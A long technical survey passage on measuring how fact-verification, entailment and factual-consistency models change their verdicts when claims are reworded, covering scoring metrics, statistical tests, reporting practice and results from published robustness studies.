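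A strict score tends to fall as the family grows, even if accuracy on each wording stays the same. If a verifier is right on each wording with probability 0.98, independently, the chance that it is right on all of them is 0.98⁵, or 0.90, for five wordings and 0.82 for ten. If the errors all fall on the same claims, the strict score stays at 0.98 whatever the family size. A score of 90% on families of five may therefore be no worse than 98% on single claims, so comparisons between models or datasets need families of equal size.

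When families differ in size, a tester can estimate the score for a smaller fixed size. If the verifier is right on m of a family's n wordings, the chance that k wordings chosen at random are all right is

C(m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Averaging this over families gives family consistency at size k. A verifier that fails on one of ten wordings gets 0 for that family under the strict score, but 0.5 at k = 5.

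Family consistency also counts a model as inconsistent when it gives the same wrong verdict on every wording of a claim. Suppose one verifier does this on 20% of claims, while another gets some wordings right and others wrong on each of 20% of claims. If both are right on every wording of the remaining claims, both score 80%. But the first never changes its verdict when a claim is reworded, so training it to be more stable would achieve nothing. The share of families with a single verdict throughout distinguishes the two, since it is 100% for the first verifier and 80% for the second.

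Other scores measure agreement without using correct answers. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* counts how many different answers a model gives to six wordings of a multiple-choice question; on average, 15% to 30% of questions got more than one answer. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) uses 1 − H/log n, where n is the number of answers in the set and H is their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The score is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if all differ. With three possible verdicts and six wordings, however, it cannot fall below 0.39, because some verdicts must coincide. Dividing H by log 3 instead of log 6 lets the score range from 0 to 1.

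*RoParQ* (2025) averages the standard deviation of accuracy across paraphrases and reports the negative base-2 logarithm of that average. Each extra point means the average deviation is half as large, and a perfectly stable model has an infinite score. A verifier that answers REFUTED to every claim gets a perfect result on all these agreement scores, so they need to be reported alongside accuracy.

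The worst-case error is the share of originally correct claims on which at least one of k rewordings produces a wrong verdict. It is closely related to family consistency:

family consistency = original accuracy × (1 − worst-case error).

In the invented example, with k = 1, this is 0.80 × (1 − 0.0875) = 0.73. The worst-case error suits a tester who worries about people rewording a falsehood until it passes, since they need only one success. *Hallucination-R1* reports how much this error grows with k in question answering. For OpenAI's GPT-5 on one dataset, a single adversarial paraphrase overturned 9.82% of the right answers, and at least one of five overturned 25.31%. If the five had acted independently, the second figure would have been about 40%, so the failures cluster on certain questions. A worst-case error means very little without its k and a description of how hard the rewriter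 tried.

Family scores also require that the verifier judge each wording in a separate call. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which each scientific claim came with two versions of a table or figure, one that supported it and one that did not. The best systems were right on both versions for 98.1% of claims, but all of the top six used the fact that the versions were paired. The best system that judged each version on its own scored 24.3 points lower. In a rewording test, a verifier that sees all the wordings at once could similarly make its verdicts match without handling any of the wordings better.

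### Shifts in the probability of SUPPORTED

A verdict can become much less certain without flipping. To measure this, a tester compares the probability of SUPPORTED before and after rewording:

Δp = p(SUPPORTED | c′, e) − p(SUPPORTED | c, e).

A trained verifier usually outputs the probability directly. For models that reason before they answer, Wu and colleagues ran each model ten times per claim and used the share of "support" answers as the probability. They averaged Δp separately for supporting and refuting evidence to identify the kind of change. If the average probability rises for both, the model has become more willing to accept claims in general. If it rises for supporting evidence and falls for refuting evidence, the model has become better at telling the two apart.

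Several types of rewriting shifted the probabilities, but the accuracy figures mostly did not change significantly. This is because most models gave nearly the same answer on all ten runs. A shift of 0.03 to 0.05 cannot flip a verdict whose probability was 0.95, but it could flip one near 0.5, so the same shift would matter more on a harder set of claims.

An average Δp of zero may hide large shifts in opposite directions. Averaging the absolute values of Δp keeps those shifts from canceling out, but randomness alone can make that average positive. If a model's true probability is 0.5 for both wordings, two estimates from ten runs each will differ by about 0.18 on average.

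Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, recommend measures that compare the full probability distributions for each input. One of these is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q over the verdicts, with M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M),

summed over the possible verdicts. With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the probability of SUPPORTED falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and REFUTED takes up the rest, the JSD is 0.02 and the flip rate records nothing. In their simulations, the JSD detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. They also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), but this is infinite if Q gives zero probability to a verdict that P allows, which happens easily when the probabilities come from ten runs.

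A model whose probabilities or verdicts stay stable under rewording is not necessarily a good one. The smallest InternVL3 model that Wu and colleagues tested had an average p(support) of 0.84 when the evidence supported the claim and 0.81 when the evidence refuted it. Rewording changed these numbers little, but the model was right on both versions of the evidence for only 4.1% of claims.

### What to compare a flip rate with

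Many prompted verifiers are partly random, so some verdicts would change even if the tester submitted the same claim twice. The flip rate between two such runs is the rerun baseline. If a verifier with two labels answers SUPPORTED with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 9.5% when p = 0.95. A verifier with this level of certainty on every claim would show nearly all of the 10% flip rate in the invented example, even if rewording had no effect on its verdicts.

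Randomness distorts the error rate even more when it is measured only on claims the verifier originally judged correctly. Suppose a verifier guesses on certain hard claims and is right half the time. Of the claims it gets right at first, it will get half wrong on the next run, and the tester will record these as failures caused by rewording.

The tester should rerun the reworded claim as well as the original. Let p and q be the probabilities of SUPPORTED for the two wordings. Independent runs on the two wordings disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates, p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), leaves exactly

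(p − q)².

The excess flip rate is therefore the squared shift in probability, averaged over claims. If rewording lowers p from 0.95 to 0.80, the flip rate is 23%. The rerun rate is 9.5% for the original claim and 32% for the reworded one, because the verifier is less certain about the reworded claim. The flip rate exceeds the average of the two rerun rates by only 2.25 points, though it exceeds the original's rerun rate by 13.5. Both the excess and the increase in the rerun rate belong in the report, since users will experience the extra randomness too.

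Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero removes most of the rerun flips. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the model under test. A model that gives SUPPORTED a probability of 0.51 will then always return SUPPORTED, and at 0.49 it will always return REFUTED, so a tiny shift in probability can become a certain flip. It is better to test at the temperature users will get and to run each wording several times. If users will see the majority verdict of three runs, the test should use that verdict too. When a single run returns a given verdict with probability p = 0.95, taking the majority lowers the rerun rate from 9.5% to 1.4%.

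The rerun baseline can show that wording matters, but not that a particular kind of change matters more than any other, which Yang and colleagues argue researchers often overlook. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions whose answers should not depend on it. For comparison, they had a separate model paraphrase one sentence of each question, editing about the same share of the text. An 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase. The first rate alone would look like evidence of bias, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small difference but probably a real one.

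Matching the amount of editing matters because larger edits cause more flips. On two yes-or-no questions about 100 patient descriptions, paraphrases that changed 5% of the text flipped 5–6% of answers, while those that changed 60% flipped 13–14%. Yang and colleagues then used matched paraphrases to re-examine an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical decisions. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for the same model and the same version of the text, which had exclamations and emphatic words.

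Yang and colleagues also ran the rerun comparison on the same data. In 14 of 24 combinations of change, question and model, the effect of the change exceeded the model's randomness, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a matched paraphrase. They caution that the two comparisons use different statistics, so the choice of baseline does not explain all of that difference. With 100 patient descriptions, the tests could also have missed small effects. If some paraphrases changed the meaning, the paraphrase baseline was too high.

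In the medical studies, sensitivity to paraphrase hid the effect of gender, but in a rewording test for claim verification it is the fault being measured. A verifier that flips on 10% of existential restatements is no better for also flipping on 10% of other paraphrases. The matched paraphrase is useful for testing whether the construction itself causes the flips. Turning "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" into "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt" takes three word edits (one replacement and two additions) on an eight-word claim. Replacing "movie" with "film" takes one. If the restatement causes more flips than the synonym, the number of edits may be the reason, so the right comparison is an ordinary paraphrase that also takes three edits.

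### Statistical tests

All the verdicts in a rewording test come in pairs, and using the pairs makes the results more precise. Miller's formula for the standard error of a paired difference is

SE = √(Var(d)/n),

where d is the difference in score on each claim and n is the number of claims. In the invented example, d is −1 for 70 claims, +1 for 30 and 0 for the rest. The standard error is 0.99 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy drop runs from 2.1 to 5.9 points. Treating the originals and rewordings as two unrelated samples would give an interval from 0.4 to 7.6.

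Pairing also helps when comparing two verifiers on the same claims, though the comparison can still require many claims. Suppose one verifier flips on 10% of 1,000 claims and another on 8%, and both flip on the same 3%. The 2-point difference has a margin of error of 2.1 points, so it could be due to chance. A tester needs about 2,350 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

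Running the model several times on each claim can reduce the number of claims needed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise from rerunning a model on the same questions from the noise from the choice of questions. In paired comparisons, the noise from rerunning was usually larger. On a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant, but by only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over many runs. Averaging cannot remove the noise from the choice of questions, so reducing that noise requires more claims.

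For a score with no simple formula, such as resilience, the usual method is the paired bootstrap:

1. Draw n claims at random from the n in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each claim drawn, keep all its wordings and the verdicts of every model on them.
3. Compute the difference of interest on this new set.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

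Paraphrases of one question are not independent, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions. The 2019 rules produced about eleven rewordings of each claim. If outcomes for two rewordings of the same claim had a correlation of 0.5, treating all the rewordings as independent would make the standard error about 2.4 times too small. Miller found a factor of about 3 on a reading test with many questions per passage.

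A thousand existential restatements from one template give a precise flip rate for that template, but they count as only one observation of how a verifier handles new templates. To generalise to new templates, a tester has to resample templates as well as claims, and the confidence interval will be wide if there are only a few templates. Listing the flip rate for each template is often more informative.

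Testing many models and types of rewording produces false alarms. Each of Wu and colleagues' main tables contains 154 comparisons (11 models × 7 types of rewriting × 2 measures). If rewriting had no effect, about 8 of them would still have p-values below 0.05. Yang and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. This guards against even one false alarm but misses many real effects. Wu and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the significant results below a chosen level. For a level of 0.05, it sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and counts the first i as significant.

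Strict significance thresholds require more bootstrap samples. With 1,000 samples, the smallest nonzero two-sided p-value is 0.002, while a Bonferroni threshold for 154 tests is 0.0003. Reaching that threshold requires more than 6,000 samples.

A non-significant result does not show that a verifier is stable, since the test may be too small to detect an effect. To support a claim of stability, the tester should choose the largest acceptable effect in advance, such as an excess flip rate of 1 point, and check that the whole confidence interval lies below it. The tester can also check the procedure by running it on two sets of verdicts from the same model on the same unchanged claims, where it should find no effect.

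### What to report

At a minimum, a report on a rewording test should contain:

- The number of original claims, the number of rewordings of each, and the templates or rewriting models and prompts that produced them.
- The correctness rate for each type of rewording, the size of the sample behind it, and whether the tester removed faulty rewordings before scoring.
- For each correct label, a table of verdicts before and after rewording. Readers can calculate the accuracy drop, the flip rate and McNemar's statistic from this.
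- The flip rate for each type of rewording, beside the rerun rates of the original and reworded claims.
- For families, the family size, the share with every verdict right and the share with a single verdict throughout.
- Separate results for negations and other entailment-altering changes.
- The exact model version, temperature and number of runs, and how the tester combined the runs into a verdict.
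- Whether the verifier received oracle evidence or searched for its own, and whether it judged each wording in a separate call.
- Confidence intervals that treat all rewordings of a claim as one unit, with the total number of tests and any correction for it.
- The individual verdicts, as a file, so that others can compute a different score.

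## What tests of fine-tuned entailment and consistency models have found

Most of the tests in this section evaluate natural language inference models, with the premise as the evidence and the hypothesis as the claim. They usually don't involve retrieval, so if rewording the claim changes the verdict, the change must come from inference. Few of the texts are fact-checking claims, but trained verifiers are built on the same kind of model, and the more recent tests include verifiers now in use.

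### One rewording per pair

*Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (Verma, Lal and colleagues, 2023) introduced PaRTE, a test set built from sentence pairs in three entailment competitions of the mid-2000s. A paraphrasing model wrote three versions of each premise and each hypothesis. After a filter removed versions that shared too many words with the original, 2,449 remained. Crowdworkers accepted 1,350 of these as grammatical and similar in meaning, and rejected the other 45%. Verma and colleagues then read the resulting pairs and dropped another 52 whose labels were no longer correct.

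The final set has 1,126 pairs. Only the hypothesis is reworded in 602 of them, only the premise in 402, and both in 122. Four of the five models were trained on MNLI, a large entailment dataset covering many kinds of text. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-3, received only an instruction.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 53.99% | 54.70% | 15.27% |
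| BiLSTM | 51.59% | 51.24% | 16.69% |
| BERT | 72.11% | 72.55% | 9.50% |
| RoBERTa | 83.83% | 82.59% | 7.99% |
| GPT-3 | 80.90% | 79.12% | 10.12% |

The change in accuracy reveals little about how often verdicts changed. RoBERTa's percentages correspond to 90 changed verdicts, or flips, on about one pair in twelve. Of these, 52 went from right to wrong and 38 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, which is not statistically significant (McNemar's statistic = 2.2). RoBERTa flipped on 5.5% of the pairs it had originally got right and 20.88% of those it had got wrong. GPT-3 was more accurate than BERT but flipped slightly more often.

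These rates probably understate what a three-label verifier would do, because PaRTE merges contradiction and neutral into one label, "not entailed".

The 602 pairs with a reworded hypothesis are relevant to claim verification. Rewording a premise instead changes the evidence, and sometimes what it supports. In Verma and colleagues' printed example, the original premise is that a summit's security costs are "expected to top $150 million", and the reworded premise is that they will top that amount. The second premise is stronger, so a model could correctly give a different answer.

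The main results combine pairs with a reworded premise and pairs with a reworded hypothesis. RoBERTa's figures imply 75 flips among the 1,004 pairs with one reworded sentence. The flip rate for reworded hypotheses would be 7.5% if both kinds of rewording caused flips equally often, and at most 12.5% if hypotheses accounted for all 75. When both sentences were reworded, RoBERTa flipped on 15 of 122 pairs, or 12.3%. Verma and colleagues take this higher rate as a sign of weakness, but with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance.

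### Five rewordings, filtered by the tested model

Each rewording of a claim is another chance for the verdict to change. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, measured these changes using five rewordings of each hypothesis. They tested six transformers trained on MNLI and, for each model, kept only the premise-hypothesis pairs it had classified correctly. They generated the rewordings with Google's Flan-T5. The changes in wording were often slight, such as "The sweat had built up on his face" for "Sweat built up upon his face".

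The score is the worst-case error with k = 5, so one changed answer among the five is enough to count as an error. The table gives the average over the six models. MNLI is the training domain. SNLI, which is based on image captions, and ANLI, which people wrote to fool entailment models, are outside it.

| Test set | Range of original accuracy | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87–91% | 12.92% |
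| SNLI | 84–89% | 16.54% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 35–53% | 41.30% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 27–35% | 48.53% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 27–39% | 48.17% |

Arakelyan and colleagues report an overall error of 23.7% outside the training domain, compared with 12.9% inside it. About two-thirds of that increase comes from ANLI. On ANLI's last two rounds, the models were about as accurate as random guessing among three labels (33%). Many of their correct answers there must have been lucky guesses, which could easily change when the claim is reworded. The SNLI figure is a better indication of how a competent model performs on unfamiliar text.

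Larger models were only slightly steadier. On MNLI, the worst-case error was 13.81% for the base version of DeBERTa, 11.54% for the large version and 11.49% for the extra-large version. DistilBART, a compressed version of BART, had a worst-case error of 16.80%, compared with 12.35% for BART, though DistilBART's accuracy was only 3 points lower.

Arakelyan and colleagues report that more than half of the label changes caused by rewording were to the opposite label, but they count every change away from "neutral" as a change to the opposite. Their separate figures for each label show that full reversals were less common. On MNLI, at least one rewording changed the answer for 13.41% of entailed hypotheses, but only 2.78% went from entailment to contradiction. For contradicted hypotheses, 11.17% changed and 3.69% went to entailment. If a claim verifier behaved the same way, a supported claim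 whose label changed would usually become NOT ENOUGH INFO and only occasionally REFUTED.

Unusually, the tested model itself checks whether the rewording is equivalent. A rewording h′ of a hypothesis h enters the test only if the model predicts that h entails h′ and that h′ entails h. If the model also predicts that the premise p entails h, it must predict that p entails h′ to be consistent. A changed prediction is therefore a fault in the model, whether or not the two sentences mean the same thing.

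This filter leaves out every rewording the model fails to recognise as equivalent, and those are probably the ones most likely to cause flips. A model that did not recognise "There is a movie ... called Bullitt" as equivalent would never be tested on it. The filter also gives each model its own set of rewordings, so small differences between models mean little.

Some faulty rewordings may have gone undetected. Two annotators judged 99 of 100 sampled pairs equivalent, but with five rewordings per hypothesis, even a 1% fault rate means that about 5% of hypotheses have at least one faulty rewording. If all of those caused flips, they would account for more than a third of the 12.9% of hypotheses with flips.

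In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) replaced a word that the premise and hypothesis share, such as "girl", with the same new word in both. This changes what the sentences mean but should preserve the relation between them, and so the correct label. It also keeps the sentence structure and word overlap. In a final check, 91% to 100% of the sampled variants on each dataset were fluent and kept the label.

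Zgreabăn and colleagues tested several models, including some trained on a data mixture that contained FEVER. Average accuracy on the variants was close to accuracy on the originals, but scores fell as the researchers required a larger share of each problem's variants to be right. Some fall is inevitable with 20 or more variants per problem. Still, the errors cannot all have been on the same problems, so changing a word without changing the meaning must have turned some right answers into wrong ones. The models had the most difficulty when verbs were replaced.

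### Real corrections and harmless edits

Factual-consistency scorers use the same kind of model to score how well a source document supports a summary or claim. A useful scorer's output should change a lot when someone corrects a factual error and hardly at all when someone only changes the wording.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, compared how the scores from six factuality metrics changed after error corrections and after rewordings meant to preserve the facts. People had corrected errors in the summaries with minimal edits. An OpenAI model reworded the summaries with changes such as paraphrasing, simplifying, substituting synonyms and adding negations that preserve the meaning. The metrics included MiniCheck, a trained verifier based on Flan-T5, and a prompt that had GPT-4o mini rate the summary directly.

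Most of the trained scorers gave corrected summaries higher scores, but some, including AlignScore and UniEval, were too sensitive to harmless edits. For some scorers, a superficial change moved the score more than a real correction did. MiniCheck handled most edits better but was highly sensitive to negation. For example, one edit changed a statement that an author was mistaken about the day of their ACT test to say that the author did not realise the test was not on the expected day. Edits of this type preserve the meaning, but they often lowered MiniCheck's score. The prompted model was also somewhat sensitive to negation, but it was the only scorer that consistently distinguished corrections from harmless edits.

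The summaries already contained errors, so a scorer that gave them lower scores after a rewording moved closer to the right answer, even though the meaning had not changed. A test on faithful summaries would show more directly how often negation causes a false alarm.

Ramprasad and Wallace also found that adding a content-free phrase such as "the document discusses" to a summary typically raised the scores given by most trained scorers by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as a real correction did. In one example, which they picked for the size of the effect, MiniCheck's score for a claim about water having "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49, just below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the verdict would not have changed. The prompted model's scores barely changed when such phrases were added.

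The prompted model has a different weakness. It partly relies on prior knowledge. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it altered Wikipedia articles that supported false claims. It rated the true but unsupported summary above the false but supported one in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it rated the unsupported summary higher in 0.2% of cases. Prior knowledge can make a verdict look stable, because a model that has learned who directed *Bullitt* can give the same answer to every wording without using the evidence. This is a less likely explanation for the model's stability in the main test, where many of the sources were Reddit posts and clinical conversations.

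### Negation in long summaries

MiniCheck's sensitivity to negation seemed to be confirmed a year later. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested a larger version, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, and five other scorers on human-written summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and scientific papers. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced seven kinds of edit. These are the average scores for the court judgments, where the scorers were least stable:

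| Scorer | Original | Paraphrased | Synonyms | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Paraphrasing and swapping in synonyms barely changed MiniCheck's average score, while negation more than halved it. Mujahid and colleagues conclude that MiniCheck handles logically equivalent negations poorly, but their own check of the edits suggests that many of the negations may have changed the meaning. An NLI model compared each edited sentence with the original summary. For the court judgments, it found a contradiction in 0.4% of the paraphrased sentences and 56% of the negated ones. For the other two collections, it found contradictions in 54%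 and 68% of the negated sentences.

If those contradictions are real, MiniCheck was largely right to lower its scores. If it had given 0 to the 56% of sentences that contradict the original and its usual 0.84 to the rest, its average would have been 0.44 × 0.84, or 0.37. The observed average was 0.40. For the other two collections, the same calculation gives 0.18 and 0.15, and MiniCheck scored 0.30 and 0.19. All three observed scores are above the calculated ones, so on these figures MiniCheck reacted to the negated summaries no more than a sound verifier would.

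Mujahid and colleagues argue that the check exaggerates the problem, because a negation spread over several sentences can look like a contradiction when a model processes each sentence separately. That may explain some cases, but the negated summary they print contradicts the original even when read as a whole. It states that data-driven solvers do not learn from observations, while the original states that they do, and it changes a problem that "remains unsolved" to one that "remains solved".

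This also weakens the earlier result, because Ramprasad and Wallace used a nearly identical instruction to produce their negations and checked only some of the outputs. MiniCheck may well have a real weakness with sentences like the one about the ACT test, but neither study shows how large it is. The prompted model's steadiness on negated summaries is not clearly a strength either, since ignoring a negation that reverses the meaning is an error.

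The results for paraphrases are more trustworthy. AlignScore fell from 0.52 to 0.38 on paraphrased court summaries, and so few sentences contradicted the original that faulty edits are unlikely to explain a drop of that size. Retrieval may explain part of it, because AlignScore received only the passages that a search had matched to each summary sentence, and rewording a sentence can change which passages the search finds. MiniCheck received the whole document, so its advantage over AlignScore in this test may come from the extra context as well as from being less sensitive to rewording.

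Mujahid and colleagues also averaged the absolute changes in score, so increases and decreases could not cancel out. For court judgments, AlignScore had the largest average change, while MiniCheck was among the more stable scorers. The researchers did not convert the scores into verdicts, so how often rewording a claim changes its verdict remains unknown.

### Word overlap in current verifiers

Trained verifiers still seem to depend partly on the words a claim shares with its source. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested three MiniCheck models and two of OpenAI's GPT models on the datasets in LLM-AggreFact. They grouped claims by the share of adjacent word pairs that also appeared in the source. All five models rejected supported claims more often when this overlap was low and accepted unsupported claims more often when it was high. In summaries and long answers, the models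 caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap.

This suggests that removing shared words from a claim could make a model wrongly reject it after correctly judging the original to be supported. But Godbole and Jia compared different claims, and those with little overlap may be harder for other reasons, such as combining several facts. Mujahid and colleagues compared versions of the same text, and MiniCheck's average score hardly changed when GPT-4o replaced words with synonyms. The two findings are compatible if overlap matters mainly when it is very low, since GPT-4o was told to replace only "some common words". A better test would replace the shared words in a single claim one at a time and record when the verdict changes.

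Researchers compare the three MiniCheck models and their successors mainly on accuracy. In *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026) compare MiniCheck with two newer detectors, FactCG and their own CCHD, on LLM-AggreFact. They use F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The best versions of MiniCheck, FactCG and CCHD scored 76.5%, 78.5% and 79.7%, respectively. They trained CCHD to give matching answers on paraphrases, which likely makes it steadier, but they do not report how often any of the three changes its verdict when only the wording changes.

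Consistent verdicts across rewordings are of little use if a verifier also ignores changes in meaning. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) tested verifiers on true claims whose numbers had been edited to make them false. A verifier fine-tuned only on unedited claims was right on 94.70% of the originals but only 9.42% of the edited versions. On the rest of the edited claims, it either kept its original verdict or gave a different wrong one.

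### Transformers and the 2018 systems

Tests that ran old and new designs on the same rewordings give the fairest evidence of whether transformers improved on the 2018 FEVER systems. Those systems mostly used ESIM, which is built from the same type of network as the BiLSTM tested in PaRTE. RoBERTa's flip rate in PaRTE was less than half the BiLSTM's. However, the BiLSTM was close to guessing on those pairs, so its higher flip rate partly reflects its inability to do the task.

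Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, provide a second comparison. They collected 7,782 human-written rewordings of 1,000 reasoning problems. Three-quarters of the problems required a model to judge whether a new sentence made a hypothesis more or less likely. Their score is the probability that a model is right on both of two wordings of a problem or wrong on both. If θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right, this is

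P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²],

where E is the average over problems. On the three datasets of this type, the BiLSTM scored 73% to 75% and RoBERTa 87% to 92%. RoBERTa was also far more accurate, but the BiLSTM was at least somewhat better than chance, with an accuracy of about 60%.

Transformers also did better in Thorne's tests on FEVER, where RoBERTa lost less accuracy than ESIM on the same rule-generated claims. Srikanth and colleagues found that consistency rose sharply with pretraining but not with fine-tuning, which fits the idea that a model becomes steadier by reading more ways of saying the same thing. But RoBERTa still changed its answer on about one pair in twelve in PaRTE, which used ordinary paraphrases rather than constructions chosen for their rarity in the training data.

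### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

It is tempting to set RoBERTa's 8% beside the 21-point drop of NSMN, the winner of the 2018 competition, and conclude that the problem has shrunk by more than half. The two numbers come from different rewordings, different labels and different measures. Even three tests of RoBERTa alone are hard to compare:

| Study | Who wrote the rewordings | Who checked them | What counts as a change | RoBERTa's rate |
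|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues | A paraphrasing model | Crowdworkers, then the researchers | One rewording changes the label (two labels) | 7.99% |
| Arakelyan and colleagues | Flan-T5 | The tested model | At least one of five changes a correct label (three labels) | 11.56% on MNLI |
| Srikanth and colleagues | Crowdworkers | One of the researchers | Two wordings get different labels (two labels) | 8.1–13.7% |

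The higher second rate doesn't show that RoBERTa was less stable in that test. In PaRTE, a single rewording overturned 5.5% of the model's right answers. If five rewordings each had an independent 5.5% chance of overturning a right answer, at least one would do so on 25% of pairs. Arakelyan and colleagues observed less than half that rate. Their rewordings may have been easier for the model, which had accepted them all, or the flips may have clustered on a few difficult hypotheses.

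Srikanth and colleagues also had two language models reword the same problems, checked the results by hand and ran the same RoBERTa models on them. On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent on the machine rewordings than on the human ones. The human rewordings used more new words and differed more in sentence structure, partly because the writers were given the whole problem and the language models were not.

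The writers also had more freedom with the meaning. Srikanth and colleagues accepted any rewording that kept the label and fitted the situation, so "The man got a discount" could become "The man saved 10% with a coupon". In fact-checking, evidence that supports the first sentence may not support the second, because the second makes a stronger claim. Added detail may therefore explain part of the gap between human and machine rewordings. Two verifiers can be ranked only if they have judged the same claims in the same wordings, with the same labels and the same rule for counting a change.

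## What tests of language models have found

General language models have read far more ways of stating a fact than models trained only on FEVER, so one would expect their verdicts to depend less on wording. Three studies seem to disagree about whether they do, but the studies made different kinds of changes and scored them differently, and their results on ordinary rewordings are closer than their main findings suggest. Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) conclude in *FACTEVAL* that language models are brittle to small changes in a claim. Wu and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy in most of the models they tested. Gu and Chen report that one model answered 98.9% of their original questions correctly but got every version of the question right in only 60.3% of cases.

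### Small edits to FEVER claims

Mamta and Cocarascu tested four models on FEVER claims with human-selected evidence. One was BERT, fine-tuned on FEVER. The other three, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, were small general models that received only a prompt. The researchers made 16 kinds of edit to the claims and did not change the evidence.

Many of these edits add noise rather than reword the claim. The most damaging one replaced letters with digits and symbols, as in "M3xican", and at its heavier setting it cut Mistral's accuracy from 83.82% to 42.98%. Another shuffled the words, which can destroy the meaning. Only a few edits are meant to leave a well-formed sentence with the same truth conditions, and the table gives label accuracy for four of them. The tautology edit adds the phrase "and true is true" three times to the end of the claim.

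| Model | Original | Contractions | Numbers as words | Synonyms | Tautology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 94.01 | 81.36 | 81.58 | 81.35 | 80.26 |
| Llama, no examples | 57.43 | 47.55 | 47.21 | 46.82 | 44.73 |
| Llama, with examples | 66.63 | 63.25 | 63.18 | 63.19 | 41.18 |
| Mistral, no examples | 72.73 | 70.32 | 70.22 | 69.72 | 66.51 |
| Mistral, with examples | 83.82 | 81.87 | 81.80 | 81.22 | 77.51 |
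| Gemma, no examples | 77.44 | 75.74 | 74.70 | 74.26 | 74.14 |
| Gemma, with examples | 61.25 | 49.54 | 49.20 | 49.00 | 56.66 |

BERT's accuracy fell 12 to 14 points after each edit, but the edits probably caused little of the drop. Changing "did not" to "didn't" affects different claims from writing "23" as "twenty-three", and a nine-word claim often contains neither "did not" nor a number. Yet BERT's accuracy was almost the same after both edits, and after expanding "didn't" to "did not" (81.82%). Llama's results without examples are even stranger, since it scored lower on the contractions (47.55%) than on claims with some letters replaced by lookalike characters (49.75%).

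More likely, the edited claims share some other difference from the originals. Some of the printed examples have extra spaces around the punctuation, and others have lost their capital letters. Changing a verdict because of a space is a fault in a verifier, but it is not sensitivity to wording.

Mamta and Cocarascu's figures for Gemma with examples appear inconsistent. The attack success rate they report is roughly the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. Their rate of 7.11% for contractions fits an original accuracy of about 53.3%, but the table lists 61.25%. If 53.3% is correct, contractions lower Gemma's accuracy by about 4 points instead of 12.

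Contractions change the claims least, so using them as the baseline is one way to allow for a shared cause. Relative to that baseline, and leaving out Gemma with examples, synonyms lower scores by at most 1.5 additional points, and writing numbers as words lowers them by at most about 1 point. The synonym figure may be too high because some replacements changed names, such as the film title "A Good Day to Die Hard", which became "A nice Day to Die Hard".

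Adding the tautology lowered scores by another 1 to 4 points for most models, but by 22 for Llama with examples. That version of Llama is a base model, trained to continue text rather than follow instructions, and the odd ending may have broken the pattern set by the examples in its prompt. Few people would write such a claim, though someone trying to get a false claim past a checker might.

### Rewrites of scientific claims

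Wu and colleagues tested a common kind of rewording, in which a researcher asks a language model to polish a sentence. The claims come from SciClaimEval, where each has both supporting and refuting evidence, so the supported and refuted sets contain the same sentences. Eleven open models that can read images, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, judged about 788 such pairs before and after rewriting.

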